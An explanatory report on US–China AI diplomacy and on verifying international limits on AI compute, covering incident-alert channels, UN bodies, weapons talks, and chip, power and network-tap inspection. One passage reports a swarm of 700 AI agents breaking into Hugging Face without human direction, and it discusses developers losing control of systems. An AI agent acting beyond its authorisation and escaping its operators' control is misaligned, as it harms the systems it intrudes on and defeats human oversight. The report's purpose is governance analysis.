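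On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they did not discuss chip export controls. China's commerce ministry counts this round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, but economic officials have taken over under Trump. The dialogue therefore has senior leaders, but they do not specialise in weapons or in testing models.

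Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
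|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration now calls the same technology "super intelligence". The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. A hacking program that escaped its operators' control would clearly be an AI incident but might not be a superintelligence incident in that narrower sense. The difference will probably cause trouble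 only if one government wants an excuse not to report an incident.

Neither text requires either government to do more than talk. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations depend less on the two presidents.

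Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), but neither had committed to slowing AI development. China's public summary did not mention testing. A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the November exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

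### What a warning could achieve

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If a similar swarm got into a Chinese telephone network, Chinese security officials would see a large attack coming from American servers and might retaliate. If Washington quickly told them that a company had lost control of its agents and was shutting them down, they would have a reason to wait.

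This only works if the officials in Beijing believe the message. How far it should change their minds depends on how often Washington would send the same message after a deliberate attack:

Chance of an accident, given the message = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that an incident was an accident, a message from Washington saying so may change that estimate. If Washington would send the message after 90% of real accidents and 30% of attacks, the chance of an accident rises to 75%. If Washington would be just as likely to send it after an attack, the chance stays at 50% and the message is useless. Beijing can't observe how likely Washington is to call an attack an accident, but it can learn something about this from how honestly Washington reports smaller incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related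 case for a "habit of talking" before an emergency.

The channel also needs rules. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), lists named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Sun thinks the United States and China can agree on these without trusting each other, because both are vulnerable. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 on when an alert was required. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

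A serious AI incident is much harder to define than a possible nuclear explosion. Governments could start by requiring an alert whenever a developer loses control of a system that has entered computers in the other country. But the developer would usually know first, and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore points out that the plan gives companies no role.

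Direct lines between the United States and China have worked poorly in past crises. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In both cases the line existed or could have been opened within minutes, but Chinese leaders had political reasons not to answer. A channel for technical staff might avoid some of this problem, since engineers can exchange server addresses without appearing to forgive the other government.

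Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make a military AI crisis less likely from those that reduce the damage once one has begun. The incident channel belongs mainly to the second group, and it doesn't limit what either country builds.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi may have agreed to a limit on the use of AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called this one of the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

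Bessent described the rule in two ways. In one version, it covered "any military decisions" made by AI, so a drone couldn't attack a target it had picked until a person had some part in the decision. In the other, a human had to be involved before either side launched a "major military operation", so a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones pick their own targets.

The Chinese account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control, but he doesn't mention military decisions. That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Both governments published the nuclear statement after Lima. Until Beijing also publishes the Shenzhen understanding, it is best treated as an American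 description of a conversation.

Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents later that day. The three declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

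### The United Nations panel and dialogue

China says the UN should be the main place to govern AI and that its talks with the United States are supplementary. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), two days after the Washington texts came out. The position suits China because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and many have close ties with Beijing.

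In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. No more than two may have the same nationality. The panel reviews research on AI's risks and benefits and publishes an annual report, but it is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Climate negotiators have long relied on a similar but much larger body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

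The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to all UN members, and companies and researchers also take part. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each meeting results in a summary by its two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments don't have to sign or follow the summary.

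Both bodies are also limited to civilian AI, so they have no authority to ask about the Chinese army's procurement or Russia's drones. They could help a ministry in Tehran or Nairobi understand what a frontier model can do, and an agreed account of the risks might make later negotiations easier.

The Trump administration objects to international bodies as such. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by such bodies to assert central control over AI. In Shenzhen, Trump proposed protecting national sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations", naming the International Criminal Court, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). But he has been willing to make bilateral deals with Xi. As a result, Washington discusses AI risks with its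 main rival while voting against a panel whose reports are not binding.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments discuss military AI in a separate forum in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty and its later protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. For 13 years, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026, they decided to start developing international rules.

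Experts now have two years to prepare a text, but the treaty's members haven't settled whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat. The members decide by consensus, so either country can block a text it dislikes. That makes a weak result likely, although any text they adopt will have the support of the main military powers.

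China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it has defined them narrowly, by five features. These include that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it learns and expands its abilities by itself. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and a ban based on that definition would still allow ordinary drones that pick their own targets, including China's.

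In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. In 2025 the United States, which had backed the earlier resolutions, also voted against that year's resolution. These resolutions are not binding.

These talks matter for containment because they deal with weapons that chip controls fail to stop, such as Russia's V2U drone. A treaty could forbid drones from picking their own targets, whatever chips they contain. But Russia would have to accept the treaty, and it is hard to imagine it doing so while it uses such drones in a war.

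### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of meetings in 2023, called REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain". The texts from these meetings are voluntary, and support for them has fallen.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
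| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

About 85 countries attended the meeting in Spain, and most declined to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants everyone to show restraint but fears being the only one that does. The Netherlands, which hosted the first summit, did not invite Russia to it.

The United States may have refused more because Trump dislikes international rules than because of the document itself, since earlier administrations had promoted similar principles. China's refusal in 2024 is harder to explain. The Seoul text called for human control over nuclear weapons, and two months after rejecting it, China agreed with Biden in Lima to a narrower version of the same idea. Beijing may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text. It may also prefer making a statement with the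 United States as an equal to endorsing one written by dozens of American allies. If so, bilateral talks are the better place to seek Chinese promises on military AI, but a single case is weak evidence.

### China's own organisations

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Li said that a few countries and companies could monopolise AI and that China wanted to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, which Asia Times describes as mainly from the Global South.

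Developing countries have good reasons to be interested in working with China on AI. In 2024, a UN advisory group compared seven major AI governance efforts outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of them. Those countries can download a Chinese model for free, and the Chinese government also offers training and technical help. Many officials in Africa and South-East Asia worry more about being unable to afford AI than about losing control of it, while Western summits have tended to concentrate on loss of control.

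The partnerships also bring China customers. A country that builds its public services around Qwen models and Huawei chips will find it expensive to switch, and its engineers will learn Chinese technical standards. If enough countries do this, China could gain votes for those standards in international bodies. The United States has similar ambitions. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications, so that other countries would depend less on America's rivals.

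The Shanghai initiatives can include neglected countries and build a rival order at the same time. Outsiders could judge which aim dominates by looking at how the new organisation takes decisions. If its members can elect leaders who disagree with Beijing and adopt rules that bind Chinese companies, it will be more than a means of promoting exports. Outsiders could also check whether its standards are compatible with the UN's and with those of American developers. If they are, a customer in Kenya could combine a Chinese model with an American cloud.

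The United States has taken little part in much of this diplomacy. If American diplomats stay away from the UN panel and don't sign the military texts, China can more easily present itself as the responsible power.

### Iran and North Korea

The states that worry Western governments most take the smallest part in these talks.

| | United States | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
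| In the US–China AI dialogue | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Free to attend the UN's Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party to the conventional weapons treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Endorsed the 2026 REAIM text | No | No | No | No | No |
| Signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The treaty in the last row is the only one in the table specific to AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed. It requires governments to make AI compatible with human rights and the rule of law. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect national security, so it wouldn't affect most of these programmes even if all five countries signed.

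Iran officially supports rules made at the UN. In July 2025 it joined China, Russia and the other BRICS members in a statement that called for UN leadership on AI. But in the first General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons, in 2023, Iran abstained, as did China and North Korea. Iran's government would deeply distrust any US offer. Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its main limits, and the two countries were at war in 2026. The Washington and Shenzhen meetings both dealt with Iran's nuclear programme, not its drones or hackers.

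North Korea is even harder to involve. It voted against the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and a separate one the same month on military AI, which passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia casting the other vote against. UN sanctions suspend most official scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea, so even a friendly government would need special approval for a joint project on AI safety. North Korea also makes money from hacking, so it would lose income by promising not to use AI for that, and nobody has offered it anything in return.

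China could perhaps influence both countries indirectly. Chinese developers supply many of the best models that anyone can download, so if Beijing agreed to test new models for hacking ability before release, that would affect which models North Korean hackers could use next. A narrow understanding between Washington and Beijing might therefore do more to limit North Korea's AI than a global declaration that North Korea signed and ignored.

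### Bad faith and voluntary promises

Critics object that China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Beijing favours arms control for AI because American courts would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Communist Party would quietly let its own people ignore them. It cites Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as precedents.

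An American company could sue its government over an AI rule or report a competitor that broke it, and journalists could investigate. China has few such checks on a secret order from the Party. Soviet biological weapons are a stronger example of a secret treaty violation than nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

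Beijing's behaviour does not fit well with the claim that it is eager for AI arms control. Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. China has long refused nuclear limits for a similar reason, since it has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. A government that planned to sign anything and cheat would have no need to refuse. China has mostly offered talks, general principles and narrow bans, which restrict it little even if it keeps its word.

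The best precedent may be the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi. Each government promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security company FireEye found fewer intrusions by Chinese groups in the following year, but the decline had started in 2014. By late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency was accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have strengthened a decline that American indictments and a reorganisation of the Chinese army had already begun, but it didn't produce lasting restraint.

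That agreement called for China to give up something valuable and hard to detect, whereas a channel for reporting incidents requires much less. If an American or Chinese system runs out of control, both governments benefit when the other side knows it was an accident, so each has its own reason to report honestly most of the time. Both also have reason to share some methods for testing models, provided the methods don't reveal how to build a better weapon. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with such limited technical exchanges, though he expects distrust to get in the way.

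The talks are also slow. The second official dialogue came 28 months after the Geneva talks, and American frontier developers released several generations of models in that time. Export controls can take effect in days, as they did for Anthropic in June. The United States appears able to pursue both talks and controls, at least while the agreements remain this modest. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead.

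Governments would risk more by trusting each other to keep harder commitments. An army that secretly broke a promise to keep humans involved in attacks might react faster than its enemy, an advantage it wouldn't get from breaking a promise to report accidents. An observer who watched a drone hit a tank couldn't tell whether a soldier or software had chosen the target.

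## How an agreement could be checked and enforced

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would have to show the other how many AI chips it had, where they were and what they were running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into confirming that declared chips do only what their owners report and confirming that nobody is using undeclared ones. Checking declared chips requires equipment that engineers have mostly yet to build or to test against a determined state. Finding undeclared chips is already possible at a large site but very hard at a small one.

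### What the draft treaties would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would limit training. The strictest of the four, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, under international monitoring. The other three proposals that limit training would ban runs above 10^25 or 10^27 operations.

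Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the MIRI draft would have banned it. The draft's limit on chips is consistent with its limit on training, because sixteen H100s running for two years at 40% of their top 8-bit speed perform about 8 × 10^23 operations, just under the training limit. But a lower training limit is harder to enforce, because a violator needs fewer chips.

### Counting chips

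In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue for tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of looking for data centres. Few companies make advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so inspectors could follow new chips fairly easily. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think sales records could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

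The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes the group's proposal for a US–China deal, governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The untraced 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips.

Smuggling also makes Chinese declarations harder to verify. Epoch AI found public evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate of the total is more than twice that. The Chinese government may not know where all of them are, so it could submit an inaccurate declaration in good faith. Inspectors who found an undeclared warehouse would struggle to tell whether the government had hidden it or didn't know about it.

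### Satellites and electricity meters

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. One with 1,000 chips needs only the sort of chiller that hospitals and hotels have. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that.

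Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission, and the images can be used to check what owners declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with company announcements and finds inconsistencies. But satellite images can't show what computations the chips are running.

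Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and they run all night, when most businesses are closed. Power companies already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that each used roughly 20–40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount recorded by customers' meters, which helped it cut the theft by more than 80%.

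A careful violator would put the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips this way, and that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 of them for two years. If inspectors visit sites at random:

Chance of missing every hidden site = (1 − share of sites inspected)^(number of hidden sites)

Inspectors who visited 2.3% of sites each year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 hidden sites. That would take about 2,700 visits a year, while America's workplace safety agency makes about 30,000. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 hidden sites, so the same chance of finding at least one would require about 24,000 visits a year.

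All this depends on accurate meter readings. Chinese power companies belong to the state, which could edit the records before an American inspector saw them. The method is therefore most useful to a government looking for private companies that break the rules on its own territory.

### Recording what the chips do

The most direct way to check a declared chip is to have it record its own jobs. A feature called secure boot allows only approved basic software to run on the chip, and that software can sign a record of every job with a secret key. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and a government can do much more to chips in its own buildings. Engineers often can't repair such a flaw after manufacture, so fixing it might mean replacing millions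 of chips.

A separate device, a network tap, could instead copy the data that passes between chips. Inspectors could add taps to existing data centres. Cankaya estimates in *Research Note* that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the whole centre. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would cost 0.2–1.5% and would probably have to record random samples.

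Inspectors could then check the recordings by repeating some of the work. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how:

1. The tap records the traffic and immediately computes a short digital fingerprint of each record, so that the operator can't alter it later.
2. Inspectors choose some records at random.
3. A computer with no outside connection repeats those calculations, using the model and data that the operator declared.
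4. The inspectors learn whether the results match but never see the model.

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Rerunning the work doesn't always reproduce a true record exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. An operator might also disconnect some chips from the taps, so Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.

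These devices can show which model an operator trained but not whether it is dangerous. Inspectors need tests to determine that, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than testers can measure them. A developer might also submit a weaker model than the one it uses.

Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology in Plan A one to two years away, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Baker and colleagues give no date and expect states to be able to get round the devices until research has advanced a lot. One to two years seems plausible for a working system, but proving that it can resist a state that owns the building may take longer. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese, American and other researchers, also call for more research and testing,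 done in a way that both countries trust.

### Informants

People can report what instruments miss, such as a hidden site or a false declaration. Baker and colleagues consider protected channels for whistleblowers one of the most readily available methods, because these channels need no new technology. Inspectors could also interview staff, and intelligence agencies would keep spying.

A large secret project needs many people. If each of 100 workers independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. The 2% is an assumption, and it would be far too high in North Korea, where the state may punish an informant's family. A treaty can offer informants asylum, but they would have to leave the country to receive it.

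### A hidden site of 20,000 chips

Suppose a state secretly puts 20,000 H100s inside an aluminium smelter. By Parshall's figures, the servers and their cooling would draw about 32 megawatts, assuming one kilowatt for each chip and its share of the server, plus 60% for cooling. The site could perform 10^27 operations in two years. At the same speed, it could repeat the main training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about a week.

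The percentages below are assumptions, chosen to fit the strengths and weaknesses described above. They cover two years and compare the smelter with an ordinary, undisguised building.

| Method | What it might notice | Undisguised | In the smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | 20,000 missing chips among perhaps a million | 10% | 10% |
| Satellites | Cooling equipment and construction | 95% | 20% |
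| Power records supplied by the state | A constant 32-megawatt load | 70% | 10% |
| Devices and reruns at declared sites | Nothing, because the chips are elsewhere | 0% | 0% |
| Informants and spies | Workers, suppliers, messages | 30% | 30% |
| At least one of these | | 99% | 55% |

The last row is one minus the product of each method's chance of missing the site. This calculation overstates the total because it treats the methods as independent, while a security service that controls the smelter, the power company and the workers can weaken several at once. If the chance of detection by an informant or spy falls to 5%, the total for the smelter drops to 38%.

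The right to inspect suspicious places would help most. Parshall counts only about fifty American industrial sites large enough to hide this load, and inspectors could visit them all. China makes more than half the world's steel and aluminium, so it probably has many more such sites. The sea is a less likely hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that connections and maintenance would be severe problems there.

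Detection might still come too late. An inspection in the second month could stop a two-year run, but by then the state could have trained several models like V4-Pro and copied their weights elsewhere.

### The hardest cases

Domestically made chips are hard to count because the factory belongs to the country under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can yet hide a factory that can make frontier AI chips, but SMIC could hide part of its factories' output instead. In the earlier example of 20,000 wafers a month, a factory that reported a 10% yield but achieved 12% could divert nearly 200,000 processors a year. At about half an H100 each, these would have five times the computing power of the hidden site.

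Inspectors would have to count the rejected dies as well as the good ones, much as nuclear inspectors account for scrap. They could also count HBM stacks, since every large AI processor needs them and China makes few. But Beijing would have to let foreigners watch production at companies it regards as strategic.

Small military models are even harder to check. A developer can train a drone's target-finding program on one graphics card, and a soldier can replace the program minutes after an inspector leaves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Few armies would show a rival the code that guides their drones, because the rival would learn how to fool the drones.

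Better algorithms will bring more models within reach of small sites. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict some AI research, including work on training methods that are hard to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such limits. But research ideas use no electricity and can be written down in a few pages, so inspectors would depend heavily on people, and the rules would intrude on ordinary scientific work.

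### Nuclear and biological weapons

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check it. Iraq nonetheless ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider rights to visit undeclared places. In 1992 its inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, but enforcement failed. North Korea refused further access, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

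The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, still has no inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would expose company secrets without catching cheats. Inspection is hard partly because a vaccine factory can use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme.

Nuclear-style inspections could work for the largest AI training runs, which, like uranium enrichment, need large plants and rare machines. A promise about drone software would probably be as hard to check as the Biological Weapons Convention, because small military models, like biological weapons, can be developed in little space with common equipment. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty made a similar distinction. It left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks, according to War on the Rocks.

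However, the nuclear agency doesn't inspect the American, Russian or Chinese arsenals, and an AI agreement would have to cover the strongest powers. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. China wasn't a party, but it accepts inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so foreign inspectors in Chinese factories are conceivable.

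AMC Insights (2026) suggests modelling an AI inspectorate on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, but notes that the convention's 1997 rules still mostly work, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. AI inspectors would therefore need authority to update their methods without renegotiating the treaty.

### Punishing violations

Parshall gives a simple rule for when a government that weighs only costs and benefits would cheat:

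Chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the chance of detection is 55%, as with the smelter, the penalty must be at least four-fifths of the gain to deter cheating, and at 38% it must be about 1.6 times the gain. If leaders believe that a secret model would give them lasting military dominance, almost no ordinary penalty is large enough.

Most evidence will be ambiguous at first. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating, demanding closer inspection and finally pausing the suspected computers. If the violation is serious, other governments could impose sanctions, abandon their own limits or stop supplying chips, though stopping supplies would hurt only a state that still needs them. Russia and China can veto sanctions at the UN Security Council, so any penalties against them would have to come from groups of countries acting outside the Council.

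### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a harsher form of deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to gaining decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and perhaps by bombing the data centre if not. Expecting this, each state would hold back. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that states' existing incentives may soon create, not calling for attacks.

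For now the threat looks credible, at least against American sites. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a study finding that fairly cheap attacks could disable the best American data centres for months.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence is better than a race, because both sides slow down, but that it carries serious dangers. An attack could start a wider conflict, and sabotage would probably only delay AI progress. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers, governments could threaten only missile strikes. Much of the security that keeps spies from stealing a model's weights also keeps out saboteurs, so preventing theft makes this outcome more likely.

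Deterrence also depends on detection. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a state can't sabotage a data centre that it believes is a smelter, and it might attack a harmless data centre by mistake. The threat of attack could also make an agreement harder to reach, since a government that declares its data centres gives its rival a list of targets. Declaring the largest sites adds less risk, because satellites can find them anyway.

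*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that threats may be unnecessary if leaders understand how dangerous a race is, because fear of the resulting conflict would keep them in the agreement. In terms of Parshall's rule, cheating would then bring little or no gain. But this requires leaders in both countries to have that fear and to believe the other side has it too.

### Export controls and agreements

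Export controls can make an agreement easier to check. If AI chips come from a few suppliers and go mostly to cooperative countries, inspectors have fewer places to look. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* covers ways to confirm a chip's location, user and purpose, which treaty inspectors would also want to know. Baker and colleagues add that reliable checks on use could let American companies sell chips they can't sell now.

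But the controls can also make verification harder. They give Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle chips and Huawei a reason to make more of its own, and both increase the number of chips missing from American records. As China's factories improve, China also has less to lose if foreign suppliers cut it off for breaking an agreement. So although strict controls give Washington more to offer in a negotiation today, they may leave it with less to offer in ten years.

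Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. It could start with access to rented computing power, which it can withdraw. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use AI talks mainly to complain about the controls. If they are right, the offer would test whether Beijing will accept inspectors in exchange for looser controls.

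American and Chinese engineers could install taps in a small test centre and try to defeat them before either government agreed to any limit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends preparing verification measures through the existing dialogue with China. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.
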